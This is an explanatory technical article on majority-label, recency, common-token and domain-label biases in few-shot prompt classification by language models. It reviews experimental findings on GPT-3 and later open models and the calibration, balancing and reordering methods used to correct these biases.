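# Majority-label, recency and common-token biases in few-shot prompting, and the calibration methods that correct them

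## How a few-shot prompt classifies text, and how it comes to favour one label

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to do a task by putting a few solved examples before the unsolved one. People can use it to classify texts without a training run, for example to label a review as positive or negative, or a news story as sport or business. A well-known weakness is that the model often favours one label regardless of the text. It may favour the label that most of the examples carry (majority-label bias), the label of the last examples (recency bias), or a label whose name is a common word (common-token bias). The usual remedy, called calibration, is to estimate this bias and remove it from the model's probabilities before choosing a label.

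### From next words to labels

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", such a system gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. Strictly speaking, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, though in English most are roughly whole words. The text a user supplies is the prompt. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, appends it to the prompt and predicts again.

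A few-shot prompt contains demonstrations, each of them an input with its label. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, the paper that set out the three biases, use this one for film reviews:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, and the third stops where a label should come. The model's weights do not change when it processes this prompt. Whatever it learns from the demonstrations lasts only as long as the prompt does, which is why people call this in-context learning.

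The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap at the end of the prompt. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Zhao and colleagues mostly studied, has about 50,000 tokens. The classifier uses only the probabilities of the label names, the words that stand for the classes, which here are "Positive" and "Negative". Suppose, for illustration, that "Positive" gets 0.30, "Negative" gets 0.20, and thousands of other tokens, such as "Great" and "Very", share the remaining 0.50. The classifier drops the other tokens and rescales the two label probabilities so that they sum to one. "Positive" then has 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 and "Negative" has 0.40, so the answer is Positive.

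Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, write the rescaling for any number of classes. If $w_k$ is the label name for class $k$ and $p(x)$ is the prompt with the input $x$ in its place, then

$$\tilde P(y_k \mid x) = \frac{P(w_k \mid p(x))}{\sum_i P(w_i \mid p(x))}$$

Rescaling divides every label's probability by the same sum, so it never changes which label ranks highest. But it can hide how little probability the model gave to the labels. For example, raw probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02 become 0.60 and 0.40, even though the model put 95% of its probability on words that aren't labels.

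Whoever writes the prompt chooses the label names, usually from more than one sensible option. For SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, Zhao and colleagues wrote fifteen prompt formats, with label names that include "Positive" and "Negative", "good" and "bad", "Yes" and "No", "liked" and "hated", and "5" and "0". These pairs all stand for the same two classes, but there is no reason to expect a model to assign the words equal probability.

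Label names of several tokens make trouble of their own. The probability of such a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, C, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $C$ stands for everything in the prompt apart from the input. Each extra factor is below one, so long label names tend to score lower than short ones, whatever the input. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, call this label length bias. Zhao and colleagues avoided it by scoring only the first token of each name, such as "Ab" for "Abbreviation". This fails when two names start with the same token, as "very positive" and "very negative" do. Most later work on calibration uses one-token label names.

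### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The GPT-3 used in these early experiments was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow requests. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and produced "The small dog crossed the road." This is a reasonable continuation of the text.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. It is still trained to predict tokens, but only those of the response. Label probabilities can therefore be read off in the same way for both kinds of model, but the probabilities may differ a good deal. One of the sample instructions in Jurafsky and Martin asks for the sentiment of a sentence, which suggests that an instruction-tuned model may well have practised the task that a base model must infer from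 two film reviews. So a bias measured in a base model may differ in size, or even direction, in the instruction-tuned version.

### What can tilt the choice

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, state the whole classification rule in one line:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} P_M(y \mid x, C)$$

The predicted label is the name $y$ in the set $\mathcal{L}$ to which the model $M$ gives the highest probability, given the input $x$ and the context $C$. The context consists of the demonstrations, their order, and the template used to format them.

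The goal is to estimate $P(y \mid x)$, the actual relation between texts and labels in the task. Ordinary supervised training fits a model to that relation using labelled data. Few-shot prompting leaves the model fixed and uses $P_M(y \mid x, C)$ as a substitute. Fei and colleagues classify label biases by which part of this expression makes it differ from $P(y \mid x)$.

*Vanilla-label bias* comes from the label names: the model gives one name more probability than another before it sees any context. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a classifier whose labels are "good" and "atrocious". Because "good" appears far more often in the training data, the model tends to produce it. Liusie and colleagues point out that a label word can score well because the word itself is probable, not because it suits the review.

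*Context-label bias* comes from the prompt. The choice of demonstrations, their order and the template all affect the label probabilities for every input that uses the same prompt.

*Domain-label bias* comes from the typical vocabulary of the input more than from what any particular text says. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies patients as "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. Such descriptions mostly concern people with something wrong with them. Their common words, such as "symptoms" or "dose", will therefore be more strongly associated with "sick" than with "healthy" in the training text, and the record of a well patient contains many of the same words. The choice of label names matters here too, because the bias depends on how strongly the vocabulary is associated with a particular name.

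The three biases in the title fit this scheme fairly well. Majority-label bias is a context-label bias because how often each label occurs among the demonstrations is a property of the prompt. Recency bias is also a context-label bias, and a clearer case, because reordering the same demonstrations is enough to change it. Common-token bias is a vanilla-label bias because it depends on how often the label name occurred in the pre-training text, and it is present even when the prompt has no demonstrations.

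Domain-label bias therefore has no counterpart in the original trio. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) divides the biases more coarsely, grouping majority-label and recency bias as "contextual bias" and classing the pull of frequent label tokens as "model-intrinsic bias". Neither definition includes the vocabulary of the inputs. The three-part division is more useful because a correction can address both contextual and model-intrinsic bias and still leave the "sick" classifier biased.

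The three biases are mixed together in any single prediction, so we can observe only their joint effect. This is the label prior, the probability the model gives each label under a given prompt before it takes a real input into account. The simplest way to see it is to put a content-free input, such as "N/A", where the review would go. An unbiased classifier would give each label the same probability. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with the two-review prompt above, GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%.

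The extra 11.8 points alone don't show which bias produced them. The prompt holds one demonstration of each label, which rules out majority-label bias. Recency bias could be the cause, since the last demonstration is Positive. But "Positive" might also be the more likely word in that position anyway, and "N/A" might not be quite neutral. Separating these explanations takes experiments that change one thing at a time. The label prior also depends on the prompt as much as on the model, so the same model will give "N/A" a different score with other demonstrations, another order or another format.

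### A tilt as a shifted threshold

A classifier that labels nearly every review Positive can often still distinguish favourable reviews from hostile ones. Suppose the model gives Positive a probability of 0.93 and 0.78 for two favourable reviews, and 0.61 and 0.55 for two hostile ones (again, invented numbers). With two labels, the largest-probability rule amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so it labels all four reviews Positive and gets half of them wrong. But the model ranks both favourable reviews above both hostile ones, so any threshold between 0.61 and 0.78 would classify all four correctly.

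Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3. For one sentiment prompt on SST-2, they plotted the probability of Positive for 25 test reviews and found that the probabilities were generally too high. The default threshold of 0.5 therefore often led to negative reviews being labelled Positive. Raising the threshold to 0.68, with the same model and prompt, gave 94% accuracy on the validation set. They don't identify this as the two-review prompt, so the 0.68 can't be used to check the 61.8% above. They conclude that the biases typically result in a simple shift of the model's output distribution. Such a shift can be corrected by adjusting the outputs, without retraining the model, provided one can find out how large it is. The 0.68 threshold was the best setting in hindsight. Finding it directly requires labelled examples, and few-shot prompting is attractive because it needs so few of them.

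Moving the threshold is the same thing as giving the labels different weights. If one multiplies the probability of Positive by $\alpha_+$ and that of Negative by $\alpha_-$, and $p$ is the original probability of Positive, then Positive wins when

$$\alpha_+\, p > \alpha_-\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\alpha_-}{\alpha_+ + \alpha_-}$$

A threshold of 0.68 for Positive has the same effect as multiplying the probability of Negative by 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1, and leaving the probability of Positive unchanged. Weights are more general than thresholds because they can be applied to each label in a task with fourteen classes, where there is no single threshold to move.

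For two labels there is a third way of writing it, on the scale of log-odds. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, define the separation of an input as

$$\mathrm{sep}(x) = \log \frac{P(w_+ \mid x)}{P(w_- \mid x)}$$

where $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the two label names and $x$ here includes the demonstrations. Uncorrected, the classifier answers Positive when the separation is above zero. A threshold of 0.68 on the probability scale becomes a threshold of about 0.75 on this one. Guo and Yuan show that the label-bias corrections they compare all have the form "answer Positive if $\mathrm{sep}(x) > c$", and that they differ only in where they get the reference point $c$. One method takes it from a dummy input, for instance, and another from the average over the test inputs.

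The threshold picture assumes that the model still scores favourable reviews above hostile ones. Guo and Yuan also describe conditions in which it doesn't. The model gives nearly every input the same label, and the small differences that remain between inputs are unrelated to the right answer, so no choice of $c$ can fix the problem. Accuracy doesn't reliably show which situation applies, because a classifier that always answers Positive scores 50% on a balanced test set in either case. One has to check whether the scores themselves separate the two classes.

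### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" already had another meaning in machine learning, where a classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be right. Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that they use the word differently. They compare calibration to zeroing a scale that shows a reading when nothing is on it, with the input "N/A" corresponding to the empty scale.

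A classifier can be calibrated in the newer sense, favouring no label unduly, without being calibrated in the older sense, where its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it could be even-handed between Positive and Negative but assign 99% probability to every label it chooses and be right only 70% of the time. If a two-label classifier's probabilities did match the frequencies for the task at hand, so that reviews with a score of 0.6 were favourable six times in ten, then 0.5 would already be the best threshold and there would be no harmful tilt to remove. Work on label bias aims only to give the right label the highest probability, which is possible even when the probabilities themselves are unreliable.

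## Testing for majority-label and recency bias

Majority-label bias and recency bias both come from the demonstrations, so the test for them is to change the demonstrations' labels or order, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and see how the predictions change.

### The procedure

The test keeps the prompt format and label names fixed and uses a test set with equal numbers of each class. With two labels and four demonstrations, there are sixteen possible label sequences, from P P P P to N N N N (P for Positive, N for Negative), and six of them are balanced. The model classifies the whole test set under each sequence, or under a good selection of them, and the tester records the share of inputs labeled Positive. An unbiased classifier should label about 50% of the inputs Positive under every sequence, even if it makes many mistakes. This share is more useful here than accuracy because it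 shows which label the model favors, whereas accuracy falls with a bias toward either label.

Only some comparisons isolate one bias. P P N N and N N P P can contain the same four texts in a different order, so any difference in the model's predictions is an effect of order. P P P N and P N N N both end in Negative but have opposite majorities, so a difference in predictions is mostly a majority effect, though the second-to-last label also changes and recency may reach back that far. Comparing P P P P with N N N N changes both the majority and the last label, so it can't separate the two biases. A prompt with one demonstration has the same problem, since its only label is both the majority and the most recent.

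Predictions depend on the texts of the demonstrations as well as their labels, so each label sequence should be tested with several draws of demonstrations. The test set must also be large enough to limit sampling error. With 200 inputs, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Only the 50% benchmark requires labelled test inputs, since the order comparison measures how the model's predictions on the same texts change when the demonstrations are reordered.

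### What GPT-3 did

Zhao and colleagues first measured how much the order of the examples affects accuracy. They took ten sets of four SST-2 reviews and ran a small, 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on all 24 orderings of each set. Reordering the same reviews could take accuracy from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%. Order affected accuracy as much as the choice of reviews did, and sometimes more.

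The smallest example in *Calibrate Before Use* has two demonstrations, a negative review of a Disney sequel and a positive review of a quiet independent film. Accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review first. A model that answered Negative nearly every time would score about 51.3%, which is what recency bias predicts for a prompt ending in Negative. But recency bias alone should also produce too many Positive answers in the other order and lower accuracy about as much, and it didn't. Something else, perhaps the label names or the format, was probably also biasing the model towards Negative, and the two biases cancelled when Positive came last.

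Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model favors one label, so "Calibrate Before Use" also counted GPT-3 2.7B's predictions under different label sequences. When one label outnumbered the other, the model generally predicted it far too often. When the labels were balanced but the last two were Negative (P P N N), it strongly preferred Negative. When a single Negative followed three Positives, nearly 90% of its predictions were Negative, so in this model one label at the end could outweigh three before it. The paper's text prints that last prompt as "P P N" but gives the share of Positive demonstrations as three quarters, so it must mean P P P N.

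The same biases explain why adding a first demonstration can make a model less accurate. On DBPedia, a dataset of short descriptions in fourteen topic classes, the 2.7B model's mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the one label it had seen. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to majority-label bias, though recency bias would explain it equally well.

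Using more demonstrations or a larger model didn't reliably make accuracy more stable. Accuracy still varied a lot with sixteen demonstrations. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, the standard deviation of accuracy across sets of demonstrations was 3.3 points for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 10.2 for the small model. But on AGNews, a news-topic dataset, it was 10.9 points for the large model and 8.3 for the small one.

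Both biases also turn up when the model isn't choosing from a fixed list of labels. LAMA is a collection of factual statements with the last word missing, such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, 50.2% of GPT-3 2.7B's answers repeated an answer from one of the demonstrations, although only 24.7% should have. Zhao and colleagues then split the repeats by position:

| Demonstration | Model gives its answer | Its answer is correct | Excess, in points |
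|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 |
| 2nd | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| 3rd | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 |
| 4th | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 |

The model repeated the third answer most often, but the third answer was also right most often. After subtracting the correct repeats, the last demonstration has the largest excess, and the last two have nearly twice the excess of the first two. (The rows add up to more than 50.2%, presumably because demonstrations often share an answer.)

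### The same test on later models

Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models*, ran the majority test on ten open models. They used 25,000 SST-2 reviews and tried every unbalanced mix of four demonstrations on each. Then they asked how strongly the predicted label depended on the majority label, using a statistic called Cramér's V. For a table with two rows and two columns it is

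$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n}$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions and $\chi^2$ measures how far the table departs from what independence would give. V is 0 if the majority label makes no difference and 1 if it determines every prediction. In the simplest, symmetric case, V is just the difference between two shares. A V of 0.46 could mean that the model answers Positive 73% of the time under a Positive majority and 27% of the time under a Negative one.

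Their main test of recency concerned something else, the order of the answer options in multiple-choice questions. But in an appendix they also measured the effect of the last demonstration's label, separately for prompts with a Negative and with a Positive majority. Keeping the majority fixed in this way separates the two biases. The table gives V for both effects, with each model's accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Majority label | Last label (Negative / Positive majority) |
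|---|---|---|---|
| FLOR 1.3B, base | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
| FLOR 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.24 |
| FLOR 6.3B, base | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| FLOR 6.3B, instruction-tuned | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.21 |
| BLOOM 1.7B, base | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.27 |
| BLOOM 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, base | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.20 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, instruction-tuned | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.17 / 0.14 |
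| Mistral 7B, base | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 / not significant |

Mina and colleagues conclude that larger models and instruction-tuned models are usually less biased. That holds for FLOR, but in BLOOM the majority effect is stronger in the larger base model than in the smaller one, and instruction tuning more than doubles it in the 1.7B model, from 0.23 to 0.53. Mina and colleagues suspect that the instruction-tuning data caused this increase. Instruction tuning also reduced the effect of the last label in the same BLOOM models, so the two biases moved in opposite directions.

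The low figures for Mistral partly reflect its accuracy. A classifier that is right 90% of the time can follow the majority only in the 10% of cases it gets wrong, which limits V to about 0.20. The Mistral base model's 0.11 is over half of that limit. FLOR 1.3B is wrong 34% of the time, so its 0.46 is about two thirds of its limit of about 0.68. The Mistral base model makes far fewer mistakes than FLOR, but they lean towards the majority label nearly as much. The instruction-tuned Mistral seems close to unbiased on this task, with 0.02 out of a possible 0.14.

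They also tried a harder version with a third class, "neutral", and a neutral demonstration in the middle of the prompt. The majority effect grew in the FLOR models and the BLOOM base models, while the effect of the last label nearly vanished in most models (from 0.36 to 0.03 in FLOR 1.3B base under a Negative majority). They attribute this to the harder task, but the prompt also has a fifth demonstration and a third possible answer, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

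Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, varied the label mix more finely. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they used fifty demonstrations and raised the share of Yes answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They instruction-tuned five open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters before testing them. They measured robustness as the share of the eleven settings in which a model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays within 10 points of its best.

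They report that some models are about 90% robust to majority-label bias. On BoolQ, this figure describes Falcon-40B, which stayed within 10 points in ten of the eleven settings. It is a share of settings, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the bias is gone. F1 doesn't show which label a model predicts too often, and because 62% of the BoolQ answers are Yes, a bias towards Yes lowers the score only slightly. From the class shares alone, I calculate that a model that always answered Yes would get a weighted F1 of about 0.47 and one that always answered No about 0.21, compared with Falcon-40B's average of 0.605.

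The figure also depends on the prompt. All of these results come from prompts that open with an instruction naming the possible answers. Without that instruction, Falcon-40B stayed within 10 points in only six of the eleven settings. On a three-class task, sorting tweets about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory, it stayed within 10 points in eight of fifteen settings even with the instruction. When every demonstration in that task had the label "irrelevant", its F1 was 0.473 with the instruction and 0.157 without, roughly the score for giving every tweet the same label. Gupta and colleagues count this as majority-label bias, but much of it may be due to missing information, because without the instruction the other two labels don't appear anywhere in the prompt.

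### When following the majority is right

If the demonstrations are a random sample of the texts the model will have to classify, their labels are evidence about how common each class is, and a good classifier should use that evidence. Bayes' rule says how:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\, P(y)$$

The first factor is how well the text fits the class, and the second is how common the class is. Suppose a reader initially treats every proportion of positive reviews as equally likely. After seeing $k$ positive reviews among $n$, the reader should put the chance that the next one is positive at $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For three positive reviews out of four, this is 4/6, or odds of two to one.

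Odds of two to one mildly favor Positive, lowering its threshold from 0.5 to about 0.33, which changes the answer for ambiguous reviews but not for clearly hostile ones. Four Positive demonstrations out of four give odds of five to one. A Bayesian reader would therefore show some majority effect on a balanced test set, and the test above would count it as bias. But a model that gives nearly every input the majority label after four demonstrations is shifting its predictions much more than the evidence justifies.

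Unlike label frequency, the order of the demonstrations in a random sample carries no information, so a Bayesian reader would treat P P P N and N P P P alike. GPT-3's switch to predicting Negative nearly 90% of the time after P P P N therefore can't be justified in the same way. Favouring the most recent label would make sense only if the labels came in runs, for example if the demonstrations were customer messages in order of arrival and complaints tended to cluster after an outage.

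How much weight the majority label should get depends on how the demonstrations were chosen. If someone picked them by hand to illustrate the classes, their proportions don't show how common each class is. Small random samples are also unreliable. With two equally common classes, four random demonstrations split unevenly 62.5% of the time. Fifty demonstrations drawn from the real stream of inputs give a much better estimate.

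*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* gives a more general version of the Bayesian argument. Let $z$ stand for a possible explanation of the task, such as a rule for assigning labels together with how common each label is. After a new demonstration with text $e$ and label $y$, the prior for any label $y'$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[p(y' \mid z)] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(p(y' \mid z),\; p(e, y \mid z)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[p(e, y \mid z)]}$$

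with averages over the explanations still in play before the demonstration. The first term is the old prior. The second is normally positive when $y'$ is the label just shown, because explanations that make Positive common also make a Positive demonstration more likely. The denominator is small when the demonstration was unexpected, so a surprising demonstration should move the prior further than a predictable one.

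### Models that lean away from the last label

The test of that prediction used Qwen2.5 models and four two-class tasks. Each trial added one demonstration to a fixed set and compared the label prior before and after. Among demonstrations with the same label, the more surprising ones moved the prior further towards that label, as the formula predicts. But there was also a general shift away from the label the model had just seen, the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias. *Surprise Calibration* calls this anti-recency bias. On MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, the shift faded as the number of demonstrations rose from three to twenty.

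Adding a demonstration changes the label counts as well as the most recent label, so this experiment can't show that recency alone causes the shift. If these models also have an ordinary majority-label bias, it offsets part of the shift, and the true anti-recency effect is larger than the one measured.

Guo and Yuan found something similar in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They alternated the labels "true" and "false", starting with "true". A prompt with an even number of demonstrations was therefore balanced and ended in "false", while a prompt with an odd number had one extra "true" and ended in "true". Majority-label and recency bias would both make the model answer "true" more often for odd numbers, but it did so more often for even numbers. With ten or more demonstrations, it answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time for even numbers and 28% to 44% of the time for odd ones.

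The model may have been continuing the pattern. After "true, false, true, false", the next label in the series is "true" regardless of the text, and a base model learns from this kind of regularity. This would also explain why Guo and Yuan saw no such odd-even swings when they grouped the labels instead of alternating them. It wouldn't explain the Qwen2.5 result unless the demonstrations there also alternated.

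*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) suggests how a bias towards or away from the last label could arise. Gao and Gao studied three newer base models with three to four billion parameters, on prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". They traced the answers to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the prompt to another. About two dozen heads lower the score of whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao disabled them, the model's preference for the correct label nearly tripled, but the model also became biased towards the most recent label. These heads therefore seem to counteract a pull towards the last label. If they did so too weakly, a recency bias would remain, and if they did so too strongly, the model would be biased against the last label, though nobody has shown that this happens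 in Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.

One can't assume the direction of the bias. Putting the under-predicted label last in the prompt should help GPT-3 2.7B but could make a newer model worse.

### Balancing, reordering and averaging

The cheapest remedy is to show each label equally often. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (2025), tested this on three instruction-tuned models and four datasets, with one to three demonstrations per class and ten random draws for each setting. The clearest gains were for a rare class. In TweetEval, a set of tweets labelled with four emotions, only 8.7% of the test tweets are "optimism". If the pool of demonstrations has the same mix, four random demonstrations will contain no optimistic tweet about 70% of the time. The table gives the F1 score for that class:

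| Model | Random demonstrations | Balanced, random order | Balanced, rare class first | Balanced, rare class last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.496 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.637 |

Balancing the classes in the prompt raised F1 by five to six points in the two smaller models and by about one point in the largest. Putting the rare class last instead of first added a further one to four points. This looks like ordinary recency bias, although F1 alone doesn't show whether the models predicted the rare class more often.

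Balancing needs at least one labelled example of every class, so a fourteen-class task needs at least fourteen demonstrations, and the model must process this longer prompt for every test input. Balancing also discards the class frequencies. In a balanced TweetEval prompt, a quarter of the tweets are labelled optimistic, whatever the real proportion. Someone who knows the real frequencies can restore them afterwards by weighting the label probabilities.

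The order of examples in a balanced prompt mattered less. Szczęsny and colleagues recommend alternating the classes in a repeating cycle, from most common to rarest. Averaged over the four datasets, this beat a random order by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5 for Mixtral and 0.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Without one sarcasm dataset, the gain for the 8B model falls to about half a point. For Mixtral, grouping the examples by class did slightly better than alternating. With differences this small, a random order seems a reasonable default, especially since strict alternation gives the model a pattern to continue.

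If the demonstrations are shuffled only once, any bias from that order affects the whole test set in the same way. Reshuffling them for every test input avoids this and requires no extra runs, although the system can no longer process the demonstrations once and reuse the result. Each answer is still biased by the order used for it, so reshuffling evens out the totals without making individual predictions much more reliable.

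Averaging over orders does address the bias in individual predictions. Suppose a review would have a separation of +0.3 without recency bias, slightly in favour of Positive, and the last label moves it by 1.0 in its own direction. An order ending in Positive gives +1.3, an order ending in Negative gives −0.7, and their average is +0.3. This also works for models with anti-recency, where the last label moves the separation the other way. Each order requires a full run, so two orders double the computation, and all orderings of four demonstrations multiply it by 24. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 orderings, so one would have to use only a few, chosen so that each label comes last equally often. Averaging gains almost nothing for a model like the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the last label hardly matters.

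None of these changes removes a preference for the label name itself, which stays the same in every order. Guo and Yuan used "circle" and "square" as labels, balanced them as evenly as the number of demonstrations allowed, and tried four arrangements. All five of their models still answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions with four or more demonstrations.

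## Testing for common-token bias

When a model prefers one label name over another, the usual explanation is that the favored name is a common word. This explanation is harder to test than those for the other two biases, because a tester can't change how often a word occurred in the training text.

### Why a common word might start ahead

*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) points out that, with no context, a language model's best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. If some of this default remains once there is a context, a class with a common name has an initial advantage over a class with a rare one.

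Trained models do have such a default. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traced it in BERT and GPT-2 to a parameter in the last block that raises the probability of frequent words and lowers that of rare ones. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a similar mechanism in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. They show that a model's prediction splits into two factors:

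$$P(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{unigram}}(w)^{\lambda}\; L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

Here $p_{\text{unigram}}(w)$ is the token's share of the training text, $L_{\text{context}}(w)$ is how well the token suits the context, and the exponent $\lambda$ sets how much frequency counts. If two label names suit a review equally well but one is ten times as common, the common name is favored by $10^\lambda$ to one. That is ten to one when $\lambda$ is 1, about two to one when it is 0.3, and even odds when it is 0.

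The exponent varies with the context. Liu and colleagues measured a higher $\lambda$ after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the", where the next word is much easier to narrow down. On Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ fell as a passage went on but stayed high when they shuffled the tokens. The advantage of common words is therefore probably largest for short or vague inputs and for prompts without demonstrations. Larger models generally had a lower $\lambda$, and in Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero, so that model lowered the probability of common words. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much frequency matters among the few label names in a classification prompt.

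### The evidence from GPT-3

The best-known evidence comes from DBPedia, where all fourteen classes are equally common. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The rate at which GPT-3 predicted a label correlated with the frequency of the label's name in Google Ngrams (r = 0.67). The prompt contained no demonstrations, so the labels and order of demonstrations can't explain the result.

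When completing the factual statements in LAMA, the model often answered with a common name such as "America" when the right answer was rare. This is weaker evidence of common-token bias than it looks, because some of these answers may be sensible guesses. Someone who doesn't know where a person was born does best to guess a populous country, and people also write more about populous countries.

The DBPedia correlation has its own problems. With only fourteen labels, a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.22 to 0.89. And even an exact correlation wouldn't show that frequency was the cause, because the labels differ in other ways:

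- The prompt began with an instruction that listed the classes in a fixed order, with Company first, Artist third and Book last. A model that favored the last item on a list would predict Book too often even if "book" were a rare word.
- Some classes are easy to confuse. One of the sample texts describes Geoffrey D. Falksen, a steampunk writer, and its correct label is Artist. A model could answer Book simply because writers write books. (Across a whole dataset, this would be domain-label bias.)
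- Names differ in how many tokens they have. The frequency of a whole word says little about the frequency of its first token, which is all that Zhao and colleagues scored.

Each label kept the same name, position and meaning throughout the experiment. Fourteen data points are far too few for a regression to adjust for all three reliably.

### Shuffling and removing the list

Mina and colleagues repeated the DBPedia experiment on the same ten open models they had tested for majority-label bias. They kept only the eight labels that are a single token in every model's tokenizer: Company, School, Building, Nature, Village, Animal, Film and Book. This left 40,000 texts, still balanced across labels. The restriction also removed Artist, so they couldn't recheck the eleven-to-one ratio.

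They measured word frequency in two ways, using Google Ngrams and each word's index in the tokenizer. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of pieces, so common words tend to have low indices. Then they compared three prompts without demonstrations. The first listed the labels in a fixed order, the second shuffled the list for every text, and the third omitted the list and asked only for the document's main topic.

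With the fixed list, the models favored Company, which came first, and Book, which came last. Shuffling the list removed the preference for Company, so that preference came from the word's position, but the preference for Book remained. (The paper's discussion section says shuffling removed the effects, but its results section makes this exception for Book.) With no list, the smaller FLOR models favored Book and Nature, neither of which is the most common of the eight words by either measure of frequency.

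The appendix reports how uneven the predictions were, using a coefficient $\varphi = \sqrt{\chi^2/n}$. It is 0 when a model predicts all labels equally often. With seven labels its maximum is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.45, when every prediction is the same. Mina and colleagues calculated it once without the last label, to test for a preference for the first item (primacy), and once without the first label, to test for recency:

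| Model | Accuracy, 8 labels | φ, primacy test | φ, recency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOR 1.3B, base | 0.34 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| FLOR 1.3B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 1.97 | 1.63 |
| FLOR 6.3B, base | 0.35 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| FLOR 6.3B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 1.67 | 1.01 |
| BLOOM 1.7B, base | 0.39 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| BLOOM 1.7B, instruction-tuned | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, base | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
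| BLOOM 7.1B, instruction-tuned | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

These figures are less informative than the shuffling. In a fixed list every label keeps its position, so $\varphi$ would be just as high if a model favored Book for its name. $\varphi$ also doesn't show whether a model favors earlier or later positions. When Mina and colleagues ran the same kind of recency test on multiple-choice science questions, it picked up a preference for earlier options. The largest values also come from models that could barely do the task. The instruction-tuned FLOR 6.3B got 16% right, when random guessing would get 12.5%.

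Mina and colleagues conclude that position causes some effects that earlier work attributed to common tokens, and the result for Company supports this. But they say they could neither confirm nor rule out common-token bias, partly because they had no access to the models' training data. Something other than position favors Book, possibly frequency. Fei and colleagues call frequency only one possible cause of vanilla-label bias.

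### A test that separates the causes

A better test varies position and name independently by rotating the list of labels so that each label appears in each position equally often. It uses a balanced test set, one-token label names and no demonstrations. Averaging the prediction rates over labels gives the effect of each position, and averaging them over positions gives the model's preference for each label.

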